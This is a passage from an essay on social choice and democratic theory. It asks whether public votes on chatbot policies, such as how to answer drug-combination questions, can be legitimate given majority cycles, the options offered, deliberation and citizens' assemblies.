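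Estlund concludes that democratic authority depends partly on a tendency to reach good decisions, and he could ask why people's judgments should be considered unless they tend to be good. But the story about George and Sarah suggests that good judgment isn't the only reason to consult people. George should have asked Sarah where she wanted to go even if her answer would not have improved the vacation.

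A procedure can respond to people's judgments without using majority rule. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) describes lottery voting, in which everybody votes and one randomly drawn vote decides the outcome. An option with 67% of the votes has a 67% chance of winning. Saunders considers this democratic and egalitarian because everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome, although a minority will sometimes win.

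### How a menu-sensitive vote differs from a lottery

Saunders's system is a useful comparison for the two chatbot examples. In the cycle, whichever option enters the voting last wins. In the split vote, a short warning (B1) beats both no warning (A) and a long warning (B2) head to head.

| Procedure | Result in the cycle | Result in the split vote |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery voting | A 35%, B 33%, C 32% | A 40%, B1 35%, B2 25% |
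| Head-to-head votes in a random order | A, B and C about 33% each | B1 always |
| Head-to-head votes in an order the developer chooses | Whichever option the developer wants | B1 always |

When a majority preference exists, voting is much better than a lottery at finding it. The lottery picks A four times in ten, even though 60 people rank it last. In the cycle, head-to-head votes in a random order give each option almost the same chance of winning as lottery voting does. Chance therefore largely determines which of the three options wins, so Estlund's objection is more serious for a cycle than for an ordinary vote.

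Even in a cycle, people's opinions affect the result, which they would not do if a coin toss decided it. Once the developer has offered A and B, the votes decide between them, and 18 of A's 67 supporters would have to change their minds before B could win.

If the developer chooses the order and knows the rankings, the vote may be less fair than a lottery, which nobody controls, because the developer can pick the winner and then attribute it to the public. Kolodny's argument counts against this more clearly than Riker's does, since one party now has power over everyone else. A developer that chose the menu at random, or at least without any idea how people would vote, could better defend the result. It could compare the procedure to breaking a tie by lot, which people commonly accept without believing that the winner was the only possible one. This comparison assumes that choosing the menu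 is part of the procedure and so must also be fair.

A proceduralist can therefore defend some results that depend on the options offered, but only as the outcomes of fair votes, not as proof that the public preferred them to the alternatives.

### Losers who can win later

Nicholas Miller's *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983) argued that democracy benefits from unstable results rather than merely surviving them. Political scientists known as pluralists had long thought that democracies are more stable when people belong to many overlapping groups. Someone's opponent on religion may be an ally on taxes, so nobody loses on everything. Miller noticed that the patterns of opinion pluralists favored were largely the same ones that produce majority cycles.

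The rest of the argument, as Mackie sets it out, is that if every policy can lose to some other policy, people who lose on an issue today can hope to win on it later, even if nobody changes their mind. They therefore have a reason to keep accepting the system. In *Metapreferences and reasons for stability*, Grofman and Uhlaner distinguish stable results from people's general willingness to accept the rules of the game. In their terms, Miller suggests that unstable results help produce this willingness.

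Suppose a developer holds a yearly vote between the chatbot's current policy and the option that beats it. The chatbot answers fully in the first year, declines in the second, answers with warnings in the third, and returns to answering fully in the fourth. Over the first three years, each of the three groups gets its first, second and last choice once each. If 60 people had preferred the same policy to every other, the remaining 40 might have lost every year.

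Mackie replies that cycles can't both give every losing group hope of winning and keep out policies that most people oppose. If cycles allow any policy to win, they allow unpopular ones, and anger at those results would outweigh the comfort losers take from hoping to win. Miller had answered this worry by arguing that strategic voting keeps results near the center of opinion. But in that case, Mackie says, a group with views far from the center has almost no chance of winning.

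In Mackie's example of five voters arranged like the dots on a die, the voter in the middle can form a three-person majority with any two of the other four. There are six such coalitions, and all of them choose the same central policy. A voter on the edge can sometimes be on the winning side but can barely change the result. Mackie adds that ordinary politics gives losers some hope even without cycles, because governments fail, economies go into recession and voters change their minds.

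Mackie's dilemma seems right when there are many possible policies, because cycles could in principle lead to almost any of them. It is less convincing in the three-option example. Each policy there is the favorite of about a third of the people, and none is obviously extreme, so alternating among them might be a reasonable way to share the chatbot.

But taking turns requires further votes. In most democracies, losers know roughly when the next election will come. Participants in a developer's consultation have no such assurance, because the developer decides whether to ask again, what to ask and whom to invite. Anthropic held its vote on principles in 2023 and has since gathered public input through interviews, which don't give the losing side a chance to reverse a result. Even if a developer held another vote, it would probably recruit different people, so those who lost the first time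 would have to rely on new participants who share their views.

Training also sets much of a model's behavior until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Developers release new models often, so the wait could be shorter than a politician's term of office. But the losing side gets another chance only if the developer reopens the question before training the next model. And a later decision to include warnings won't help a user who has already taken a dangerous combination of drugs after a chatbot left out the warning.

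A developer that wanted to rely on Miller's argument could publish the date of the next consultation and promise to include the strongest rival to the current policy. Without some such commitment, people whose preferred policy would have won if different options had been offered have a grievance and very little reason to hope that it will win later.

### Why people accept decisions they voted against

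Miller's argument is about what keeps losers willing to take part. Political scientists call this willingness losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI tools could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform, aiming for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Everyone voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and strongly prioritizing domestic over foreign job applicants.

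The experiment had four groups. An AI interviewer had earlier spoken with 90 of the participants for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions, and the other 91 had no interview. After voting, about half of each set used an interactive display that showed an AI model's estimates of where other participants stood, based on their interviews, and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote, and later answered questions about the process.

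The display increased trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.01. It increased people's reported understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Its effect on their willingness to comply was smaller, at 0.34, and less certain (p = .06). Support for the policies barely changed, so the display seems to have made losing more acceptable without persuading people that the other side was right.

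The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by an estimated 0.71 among people who had not given an interview but only 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost. If so, a developer that asks people for long, thoughtful contributions may find it harder to satisfy those who lose.

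All the participants lost, so the experiment can't show how much a fair process matters compared with getting one's way. One participant who had given an interview but not seen the display said a favorable result would suggest somebody had listened, while an unfavorable one would not.

The experiment also clearly shows how acceptance differs from legitimacy. The decisions were simulated, and each participant saw a selection of profiles in which most people disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. The researchers did this so that everyone would experience a comparable loss, but the display increased people's trust in decisions that no real majority had made. A developer could use the same method to win acceptance for a policy it had already chosen.

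People can also reject a decision that has a good claim to their obedience. Losers may distrust a fair count because they dislike the winner, and Waldron's reply to them would be just as good if none of them believed it. Their reactions are still worth investigating, because people sometimes notice a real defect. Wodak reports that losing the popular vote hurt the perceived legitimacy of Presidents George W. Bush and Donald Trump, and he argues that the people who objected had a point. The unequal effect of the votes supports their objection, and it would be just as strong a reason to object if nobody had complained.

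Fulay and colleagues offered one fixed proposal at a time, though one participant wanted checkboxes for choosing which parts should go forward. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would still trust a result after learning that different options would have reversed it. A developer could test this by telling a random half of the losing voters that the result had failed a robustness check. If that half trusted the result less than the other half did, the developer would know that the result was harder to defend in public, but would still have to work out whether the vote had been unfair to the losing voters.

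## The view that authority comes from shared reasons

Waldron would tell the woman who lost the vote on risky medical questions that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. Deliberative democrats think the developer also owes her reasons. In their view, people should discuss a question before voting on it, and the result gets much of its authority from the reasons they exchange. According to List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, political theorists widely accept that democracy requires reasoned discussion among equals as well as voting.

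Theorists have claimed both that discussion makes a decision legitimate and that it makes majority cycles less likely. Either claim could be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse.

### Legitimacy and stability

Joshua Cohen gave the best-known argument about legitimacy in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). Roughly, he holds that a decision is legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it after reasoning together. Someone who only says "I want this" has given the others no reason to go along, so people have to look for reasons that everyone can accept. Cohen doesn't assume they will agree. If they don't, they vote, and he thinks this vote still differs from one that only counts the preferences people arrived with.

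This view could be right even if discussion never prevented a cycle. Suppose the 100 people in the chatbot example talk for a weekend, take each other's arguments seriously, and keep the same rankings. Whichever option wins, about two-thirds still prefer another one, but each person now knows why the others disagree.

Cohen's ideal also lets people help decide the options, since each person can put issues on the agenda and propose solutions. A consultation whose options the developer fixed in advance fails this condition, even if its result passes every robustness check. OpenAI's participants explained their rankings in writing to the researchers but not to each other. Anthropic's participants could add statements but not discuss them.

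The political theorist David Miller (not Nicholas Miller, who welcomed instability) argued in 1992 that discussion can also make results more stable. John Dryzek and Christian List developed the idea in 2003. They argued that people who still disagree about the answer may come to agree on what the disagreement is about, which List calls meta-agreement. Ingham counts Cohen among those who think discussion may prevent cycles, so Cohen may also accept the claim about stability. That claim is empirical, and researchers have tested it.

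### Preferences along a single line

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences were single-peaked in the example of the refusal settings from 0 to 10, because each person liked a setting less the further it was from their ideal. With three options, single-peaked means that nobody ranks the middle one last.

The options can be ordered on a line from answering fully (A) through answering with warnings (B) to declining (C). The 35 people who rank them A, B, C and the 33 who rank them B, C, A fit this order. The 32 who rank them C, A, B don't, because they prefer A to B even though B is closer to their first choice.

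Now suppose discussion brings all 100 people onto one line without changing anyone's first choice. The winner depends on which line they adopt.

| What people decide the question is about | Order of the options | Who changes their ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cautious the chatbot should be | A, B, C | The 32 now rank B above A | B, by 65–35 over A and 68–32 over C |
| How much the chatbot should tell the user | C, A, B | The 33 now rank A above C | A, by 67–33 over B and 68–32 over C |

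Either discussion would end the cycle, but the developer would get different instructions from each. Whoever writes the briefing materials could therefore have much the same power as whoever sets the order of the votes.

To adopt the line about caution, the 32 also have to set aside their worry that hedged answers give false reassurance. Cohen would not object if the others had answered this worry, but if they had changed the subject until the 32 stopped raising it, the result would be less legitimate by his standard, even though it would be stable.

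### What happened when people deliberated

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this effect in deliberative polls. The organizers interview a random sample of people about an issue, send them balanced briefing materials, and invite them to spend a weekend discussing it in small groups and questioning experts with opposing views. Afterward the participants answer the interview questions again.

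The researchers used nine polls in which people had ranked options on a total of 13 issues. Six were for Texas electric utilities and covered how to meet electricity demand. Three of these also covered broader goals, such as low cost and environmental quality. The three polls outside Texas covered making Australia a republic, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut.

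They measured how close the rankings were to single-peaked by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. If nobody is indifferent between options, this share can't fall below two-thirds with three options or one-third with four. The original chatbot cycle scores 0.68, so it is almost as far from single-peaked as three options allow.

On average, the share rose by 0.10 after discussion. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention and by 0.12 on the electricity goals, but on the three issues that had received the most attention, it didn't rise on average. List and colleagues had predicted this pattern because people have usually already discussed well-known issues.

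Agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so participants had not simply converged on an answer. List and colleagues also considered whether participants were just copying the rankings of politicians they liked, which would make preferences more orderly without any shared reasoning. But the share whose rankings fitted one line rose by 0.15 among the participants who knew most at the end of the poll, and by only 0.05 among the rest. This suggests that learning mattered, although the better-informed participants may have differed in other ways too.

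Discussion also changed the Condorcet winner on eight of the 13 issues. A developer could therefore get different results from people who answer a survey alone and similar people who have discussed the same options.

These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the effect of the discussions from that of the briefing materials. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues ran an experiment within the New Haven poll to separate the two (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, 2010). Of 1,032 people interviewed, 133 attended. The organizers randomly assigned half of the small groups to discuss the local airport first and then whether towns should share property-tax revenue. The other half did the reverse. Participants answered the questions again between the two sessions.

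On revenue sharing, the share of people who fitted one line rose from 0.52 before the poll to 0.80 at the end. By the middle questionnaire, it had risen by 0.21 in the groups that discussed revenue sharing first and by 0.07 in those that discussed the airport first. By the end of the weekend, it had risen by another 0.21 in the groups that discussed revenue sharing second and fallen by 0.02 in the others. This is good evidence that the discussion itself had an effect.

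On the airport, the share rose only from 0.77 to 0.81, and the sessions made little difference. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people already knew the issue. In the year before the poll, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on airport expansion but mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

How a chatbot should answer a question about drug combinations is probably more like revenue sharing, since few people have debated it. Whether chatbots are politically biased may be more like the airport. But neither study included questions about AI, and the two overlap because the New Haven poll is one of the nine that List and colleagues used.

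### Whether discussion can remove a cycle

Ingham accepts the New Haven finding but denies that it shows what deliberative democrats need to show. Both issues had a Condorcet winner before anyone discussed them, so there was no cycle for discussion to remove. If discussion is supposed to remove cycles, he argues, researchers should test it on issues where cycles exist beforehand. He is criticizing the New Haven experiment, but his objection probably applies to much of the larger study too, since List and colleagues report Condorcet winners from before the discussions as well as after.

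The polls may still be evidence that discussion helps to prevent cycles, which is what List and colleagues set out to test. Suppose 90 of 100 people fit the line A, B, C, so that only 10 rank B last. In a cycle like the original one, one majority prefers A to B and another prefers C to A. Anyone in both majorities ranks C first, A second and B last, so the majorities share at most 10 people. Their sizes therefore add up to at most 110, and the smaller has at most 55 people. In the original cycle, 32 people ranked B last, and the two majorities had 67 and 65 people. A cycle among three options is still possible when people are closer to one line, but fewer of them would have to change their minds to break it.

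Ingham's other objection is harder to answer. Agreeing on what a dispute is about doesn't help if the dispute has more than one dimension. When options vary in several ways and people like compromises, a Condorcet winner almost never exists. Participants might agree completely that a chatbot policy should be judged by its detail and its warnings, and still have no policy that beats every other. To avoid this, they would have to agree that only one dimension matters, and Ingham finds it mysterious why discussion would lead them to agree on that.

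List and colleagues suggest how it might happen. Coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is cleaner and more expensive still. Cost and cleanliness are separate considerations, but sorting the options by either one gives the same order, so people can treat the choice as a single trade-off.

The meta-agreement that is supposed to protect a result from menu-sensitivity can itself depend on which options are on the menu. If someone adds nuclear power, which is clean but worries some people because of its waste, the options may no longer fit on one line.

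Another solution, from David Miller, is for people who discover several dimensions to vote on each one separately. This produces an answer, but a majority may prefer a different one. In the earlier example of three chatbot rules, two-thirds of people rejected each rule when they voted on it separately, yet two-thirds preferred adopting two of the rules together to adopting none.

### Justifying a choice against the alternatives

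If discussion leaves a cycle in place, the developer still has to choose something. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn argue that such a choice can be legitimate if the chooser justifies it properly. They think Riker misunderstood the impossibility theorems when he concluded that there was nothing special about democratic choices, and that many of his critics misunderstood them too, by denying that they were relevant. They say that politics exists because goals conflict, and that governments therefore have to explain the trade-offs they make.

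Patty and Penn begin with the US Supreme Court's attempts to decide when politicians have drawn electoral districts unfairly. In a 2004 case, all the justices agreed that severely unfair districting is incompatible with democratic principles. But across that case and an earlier one, justices and litigants had proposed at least six standards for identifying it, and none won a majority. The standards can also conflict, because the most compact districts may not be the most politically neutral. Patty and Penn think many important political decisions are like this.

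*The Possible Dream*, Nou's review of the book, sets out the conditions of the book's theory. A legitimate decision comes with a justification that states a principle and uses it to compare the chosen option with the alternatives. Each step must be consistent with the principle, later steps must follow from earlier ones, and the justification must explain why it leaves out some alternatives.

Suppose the developer's principle is that the majority should decide between any two options, and that the developer may leave out an option if a majority prefers one it did consider. The developer can then justify any of the three options in the original cycle.

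| Choice | Reason for choosing it | Reason for leaving out the remaining option |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fully (A) | 67 in 100 prefer it to B | 68 prefer B to C |
| Answer with warnings (B) | 68 in 100 prefer it to C | 65 prefer C to A |
| Decline (C) | 65 in 100 prefer it to A | 67 prefer A to B |

The developer could not justify the fourth option, D, which was a full answer after a long advertisement. D beats only B, so the developer would have to argue that a majority preferred D to B. It would also need a reason for leaving out A, and it has none, because majorities prefer A to both B and D.

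This constraint matters, because the group in the opening example reached D by voting honestly on an agenda. But the theory doesn't determine which of the other three to choose, and a developer that privately favored one of them could write the justification after seeing the rankings. The developer can't honestly tell the 65 people who prefer declining to a full answer that the public wanted a full answer, but it can tell them that a majority would also have objected to declining.

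The choice of principle matters just as much. If the developer uses Borda's points, A wins. If it picks the option that the fewest people rank last, B wins, with 32 last places to A's 33 and C's 35. As Nou notes, Patty and Penn take the principle as given and don't say which one is right. A developer could make its justification more credible by announcing the principle before it collects rankings.

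The requirement to explain omissions applies to menus. A developer that removes an option before the vote doesn't know whether a majority would have preferred it, so it needs some other reason for removing it. Anthropic gave one when its moderators removed statements that its training method could not implement. By one account, OpenAI's researchers chose four responses at random from those a model had written. Random selection may be a fair way to shorten a list, but it is not a reason to reject the responses that participants never saw.

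Patty and Penn ask less of the public than Cohen does. A company could meet their conditions with a careful memo by its own staff, even if the people it consulted never spoke to one another. They developed their theory with courts, legislatures and government agencies in mind, and Nou points out that the decisions of such bodies often rest on powers delegated by elected officials. No electorate has delegated anything to an AI company through a survey. A good justification could show that the company's choice wasn't arbitrary, but not that the company was entitled to make it.

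### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Citizens' assemblies come closer to Cohen's ideal. An assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery, who study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Several organizations want to use assemblies for AI, including the Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Because they could approve as many as they liked, similar recommendations didn't compete for votes as the two kinds of warning did in the plurality example.

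Taiwan gave the public more control over the options. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online ads, many of which used AI-generated fakes. According to Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, people replied with ideas, and 447 respondents, chosen to match the population, discussed the problem in online groups of about ten. An idea went forward only if everyone in the group could accept it.

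This rule is strict. If one person in five could not live with an idea, and discussion changed nobody's mind, a random table of ten would have no objectors only about 11% of the time. In the chatbot cycle, about a third of people rank each option last. If they also could not live with that option, a table of ten would accept it only 1% or 2% of the time, and the participants would nearly always have to look for something new.

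That might be the best way out of the cycle. The 32 people who distrust hedged answers and the 33 who want caution might both accept a full answer that lists the danger signs and gives the number of a poison helpline. If a majority preferred this answer to each of the original three options, it would be a Condorcet winner. People who could only rank the developer's responses could not have proposed it.

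In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes assemblies on a much larger scale. She suggests that AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft online, and national assemblies would feed into a global one, preferably convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

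Landemore's questions are open-ended, but the models would write the first answers. She acknowledges that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that found many models' values more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. She wants human discussion to follow because she thinks legitimacy ultimately depends on justifications that people can evaluate for themselves.

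An assembly that could amend the draft would be more legitimate by Cohen's standard, but its result wouldn't necessarily be more stable. Suppose the chatbot currently declines to answer (C) and the draft proposes warnings (B). An assembly with the views in the original cycle would ratify the draft by 68 to 32. If members could amend it first, 67 of the 100 would vote to replace B with A. The amended draft would then lose to the current policy by 65 to 35, so the policy would stay the same unless some members foresaw this and voted against the amendment.

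In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang made a narrower proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They argue that AI companies and governments would do better by slowing down together than by racing, but that none will slow down without assurance that the others will too. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't give rivals this assurance. They therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

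The pace of AI development has a natural scale, from a complete halt to full speed, so members' preferences about it could well be single-peaked. The August proposal asks what AI is for, which has no such scale. List and colleagues found the largest gain on the issue whose options had the most natural order, both among the three best-known issues and among the less familiar ones. This gives some reason to expect a more stable result from an assembly on pace, although the gain on the best-known issue of this kind, the New Haven airport, was small. But that stability would come from someone's choice of question. Members might think that which systems companies build, or who owns them, matters more than how quickly companies build them.

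The organizers usually choose the question. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, written for institutions that want to run an assembly, includes choosing and defining the issue as one of its steps. This lets a company hand over the questions it would rather not answer. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* argues that an OpenAI call for proposals would do this by centering deliberation on questions that AI companies have found a nuisance. A company would find this harder if members could change the question, or at least publish a statement saying which question they would have preferred.

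Even a good assembly shares its reasons mainly among its own members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes research on AI and democracy for concentrating on temporary groups chosen by lottery, and argues for studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Someone who wasn't among the 40 residents in Snohomish County hasn't heard their arguments or had a chance to answer them. If the assembly published its reasons, including those for rejecting the other recommendations, outsiders could at least judge its reasoning.

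## The view that a result is evidence of what the public wants

Joshua Cohen had answered Riker with a different argument before he published his account of deliberation in 1989. According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015), the California Institute of Technology held a conference in 1985, partly to celebrate Riker's work. Jules Coleman presented a paper criticizing that work, and Cohen was the discussant. In 1986, Coleman and John Ferejohn published one reply to Riker, and Cohen published another, *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy*.

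Riker assumed that a populist has to define the popular will as whatever a fair voting rule produces. On that definition, "the popular will" has no definite meaning if fair rules produce different winners. Coleman and Ferejohn replied that a populist can instead think the popular will exists apart from the vote, and that the vote is evidence of it. A patient still has a temperature when two thermometers give different readings, though the difference is a reason to trust both of them less.

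Cohen's version has three parts. First, there is a standard for correct decisions that doesn't depend on how any vote turns out. Second, votes express beliefs about which policy meets that standard, not personal preferences. Third, people adjust their beliefs partly in response to what others believe. Mackie quotes Cohen as defining the general will by "an ideal procedure of deliberation or collective choice". Real votes are an imperfect way to find out what that procedure would choose.

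Neither reply requires every question to have one right answer. Mackie says Coleman and Ferejohn accept that a vote may narrow the choice to a range of policies rather than a single one. Where no answer is correct, people only need to agree on a way to settle the matter.

A developer who wanted this kind of evidence would have to word its questions carefully. A nurse might want a chatbot to give her full answers about drug combinations but think it should give most people warnings. The developer would learn her preference by asking which answer she would like, and her judgment by asking which answer the chatbot should give everyone.

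### How far a result should move a developer

Suppose the developer wants to know whether most people, if they were well informed, would prefer answering fully (A) to answering with warnings (B), and initially thinks this is 50% likely. How much a win for A should change that estimate depends on how often A wins the consultation when most people would prefer it if well informed, and how often it wins when they wouldn't.

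In a hypothetical set of 100 questions like this one, informed people prefer A on 50 and B on the other 50. A fairly reliable consultation reports A on 80% of the questions where they prefer A, which gives 40 correct reports, and on 20% of the questions where they prefer B, which gives 10 mistaken ones. So 40 of the 50 reports of A are correct, and a report of A raises the probability that informed people prefer A from 50% to 80%.

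| Consultation | Reports A when informed people prefer A | Reports A when they prefer B | Probability that they prefer A, after a report of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| The menu alone makes A win | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Riker's word "meaningless" fits only the last consultation. Mackie points out that the 1986 replies alone don't refute Riker, because he could accept that there is a standard and deny that votes track it. But he would then have to show that a result is equally likely whichever option informed people prefer. Showing that the options offered sometimes change the result is not enough, since that could also be true of the weak consultation and even the fairly reliable one.

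Developers seldom know how reliable their consultations are. The deliberative polls that List, Luskin and colleagues studied suggest that reliability could be quite low. If we take informed people's preference to be the Condorcet winner after discussion (the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes), people's rankings before the discussion identified it on only five of 13 issues. Random guessing among three options would identify it on about four.

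Consulting people with another menu adds evidence. If two fairly reliable menus both produce A, and their errors are unrelated, the probability that the public wants A rises to 94%. If one produces A and the other B, the results cancel out and the probability returns to 50%. If the fairly reliable menu produces A and the weak one produces B, the probability is 73%. The 94% is probably too high in practice, because two menus written by the same staff for the same participants are likely to share some errors.

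### When an option wins on a menu built against it

A biased menu can provide strong evidence if the option it was built to defeat wins anyway. Suppose the developer wants A to win a plurality vote, so it lists two versions of the warning to split the votes of people who want a warning, but one version still wins. That version must have had more than enough support to beat A, because it won while the other version was competing for the same voters.

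Suppose this biased menu makes A win 95% of the time when informed people prefer A, and 60% of the time when they prefer B. In 200 questions, divided equally between the two cases, B wins 5 times when informed people prefer A and 40 times when they prefer B. A win for B therefore matches what informed people prefer 40 times in 45, or 89% of the time, whereas on the fairly reliable neutral menu it would do so 80% of the time. A win for A is much weaker evidence, because it raises the probability that informed people prefer A only from 50% to 61%.

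How strongly a win for B indicates public support depends on how the menu favors A. If the menu takes votes away from B, B tends to win only when its real support is large. But if the menu makes A win at random some of the time and otherwise has no effect, B's remaining wins are only as informative as wins on a neutral menu.

A company that people suspect of wanting fewer refusals could let critics who want more refusals write the options. If full answers still won, the result would be more convincing evidence of what the public wants than a win among options the company wrote.

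### Why a larger sample may not help

One of Cohen's reasons for trusting majorities was Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing it. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100%. If each voter has a 51% chance, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time.

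Misleading options can make a larger group less likely to be right. If the wording lowers each person's chance of being right from 51% to 48%, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right only about 10% of the time, and the majority in a group of 10,001 is almost never right. A developer with misleading options would do better to fix them than to recruit more people.

What counts as doing better than chance also depends on how the options are divided, as Estlund (2008) notes in *Democratic Authority*. Suppose A is right, and each person has a 40% chance of choosing A, 30% of choosing B and 30% of choosing C, which is that the AI declines to answer. A random guess would be right a third of the time, so these people do better than chance, and A will almost certainly win a plurality vote among 1,001 of them. If the developer merges B and C into "don't answer fully", each person still has a 40%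 chance of choosing A, but a random guess would now be right half the time, so they do worse than chance and A almost certainly loses.

Estlund concludes that nobody can simply assume that voters do better than chance. He puts more hope in discussion, and illustrates this with the old story of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. If they vote on whether the animal is an elephant, most will probably say no, since each has felt something that could belong to many animals. They will probably realize it is an elephant if they tell each other what they felt.

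### Decisions that bind even when they are wrong

Estlund, who argued against Waldron that a coin flip would be just as fair as a vote, calls his own theory epistemic (knowledge-related) proceduralism. On this theory, a democratic decision has authority even when it is wrong, because the procedure that produced it tends to do better than chance and is about the best of those that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept.

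Estlund uses a criminal trial as his model. A jailer who is sure that the jury convicted an innocent person still shouldn't open the cell, and a neighbor who is sure that the jury acquitted a guilty person shouldn't punish that person privately. They have these duties even if the jury was mistaken. But they wouldn't have them if the court reached its verdicts at random, so the trial's tendency to get things right is part of why even a mistaken verdict is binding. Still, he thinks some verdicts and laws are too unjust to bind anyone.

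Rousseau, whose idea of the general will lies behind Cohen's argument, thought a citizen who lost a properly conducted vote should conclude that she had been wrong about the general will. On his view, the woman who lost the vote on warnings should change her mind. Estlund says a good procedure can give her a moral reason to go along with the result without giving her much reason to believe it is right.

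Estlund supports this by imagining a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it. She knows that 999 of the statements are true, and she draws one that says physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund thinks she might reasonably decline to adopt that opinion, though he admits the case is puzzling, since she would have to accept that the statement is almost certainly true. His theory doesn't need to resolve the puzzle, because it doesn't require her to defer.

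Estlund's theory is fairly clear about menus at the extremes. If the menu alone decides the result, the procedure does no better than chance and the result has no authority. If the menu matters only somewhat, the result may keep its authority, provided that no clearly better procedure was both available and acceptable to people. Between these extremes, the test is easy to manipulate because Estlund measures chance by the options actually presented. A group that finds the best option 30% of the time beats chance on a menu of ten but not on a menu of two. He partly guards against this by giving more weight to the most important decisions, so a consultation that chose the right tone for a chatbot but let it give lethal advice about drugs would do badly by his standard.

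AI consultations also lack many of the conditions Estlund relies on to make a procedure better than chance. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997), he lists several, including that every adult may take part, that participants address questions of justice sincerely, and that everyone can easily learn the others' views. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's consultation was open to every adult, and OpenAI's participants couldn't read each other's explanations.

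The theory is also hard to apply to a company. Estlund argues that a democratic state has authority over people who never consented to it because they would have been wrong to refuse. In his view, everyone has a duty to help maintain just laws, and a democratic system is a good way of doing so. It is much harder to see why anyone would be wrong to refuse to be bound by a company's survey about its chatbot.

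### Whether there is anything to find

A result can be evidence of a majority preference only if that preference exists. Ingham explains that, for Riker, talk of "the will of the majority" was often like talk of the largest natural number, which doesn't exist. In the original chatbot cycle, no option beats both of the others, so a report that the public wants A above all else can't be evidence of a majority preference for A over every alternative. The consultation can still be good or bad evidence of how people compare any two of the options.

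If there is one correct ranking, the cycle could also arise by accident, because people sometimes misjudge that ranking. Mackie reports a 1988 result by the economist Peyton Young about how best to recover the correct ranking when voters judge independently and do better than chance. One good method, the Young–Kemeny rule, chooses the ranking that agrees with the largest number of people's pairwise judgments. In the chatbot cycle this is A, then B, then C, which keeps the majorities for A over B and B over C and overrules the 65 people who prefer C to A.

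But random mistakes are a poor explanation of this cycle. If A were better than C, and each person had at least an even chance of recognizing that, the chance that 65 or more out of 100 would get it wrong would be less than 1 in 500. Either something misled most of them in the same direction, or they want different things. Mistakes could much more easily explain the cycle in the Minneapolis council race, where one of the three majorities was only 15 votes.

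Cohen could rightly answer that his standard is justice or the common good, which can exist even if preferences form a cycle. But a developer who relied on this answer would have evidence of what is right, not of what the public wants, and should describe it that way. Schwartzberg suggests keeping the idea that votes express judgments but dropping the independent standard. A developer could then respect participants' considered opinions without claiming that there was a correct answer to find, but it could no longer call a result accurate or inaccurate.

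### Using votes as data and letting people decide

A consultation can be fair even if it is weak evidence of what the public wants. Suppose its results are right only 60% of the time, but it counts everyone equally and nobody chose the options to help one side. Waldron could still tell someone who lost that her vote counted as much as anyone else's. He would see the low figure as a reason to improve the consultation, but not as proof that it had wronged her.

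Treating votes as evidence also leaves the developer in charge. Suppose the developer is already 90% confident, from its own research, that informed people prefer B. The public then chooses A in a fairly reliable consultation. The developer should lower its confidence in B, but only to 69%, so it can keep its existing policy. The more confident a developer is beforehand, the less the public can change the policy, and the developer itself judges how confident to be. If the public's vote had authority in Raz's sense, the developer would have to set aside some of its own reasons for preferring B, however good they seemed.

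The difference is clearest when people are reliably wrong. If A won a consultation 20% of the time when informed people preferred A and 80% of the time when they preferred B, a win for A would be good evidence that they preferred B. A developer that treated the votes purely as data should then choose B. Mackie thinks we wouldn't want a voting rule to reverse people's judgments, even if they were mistaken. He would correct them with evidence and argument instead.

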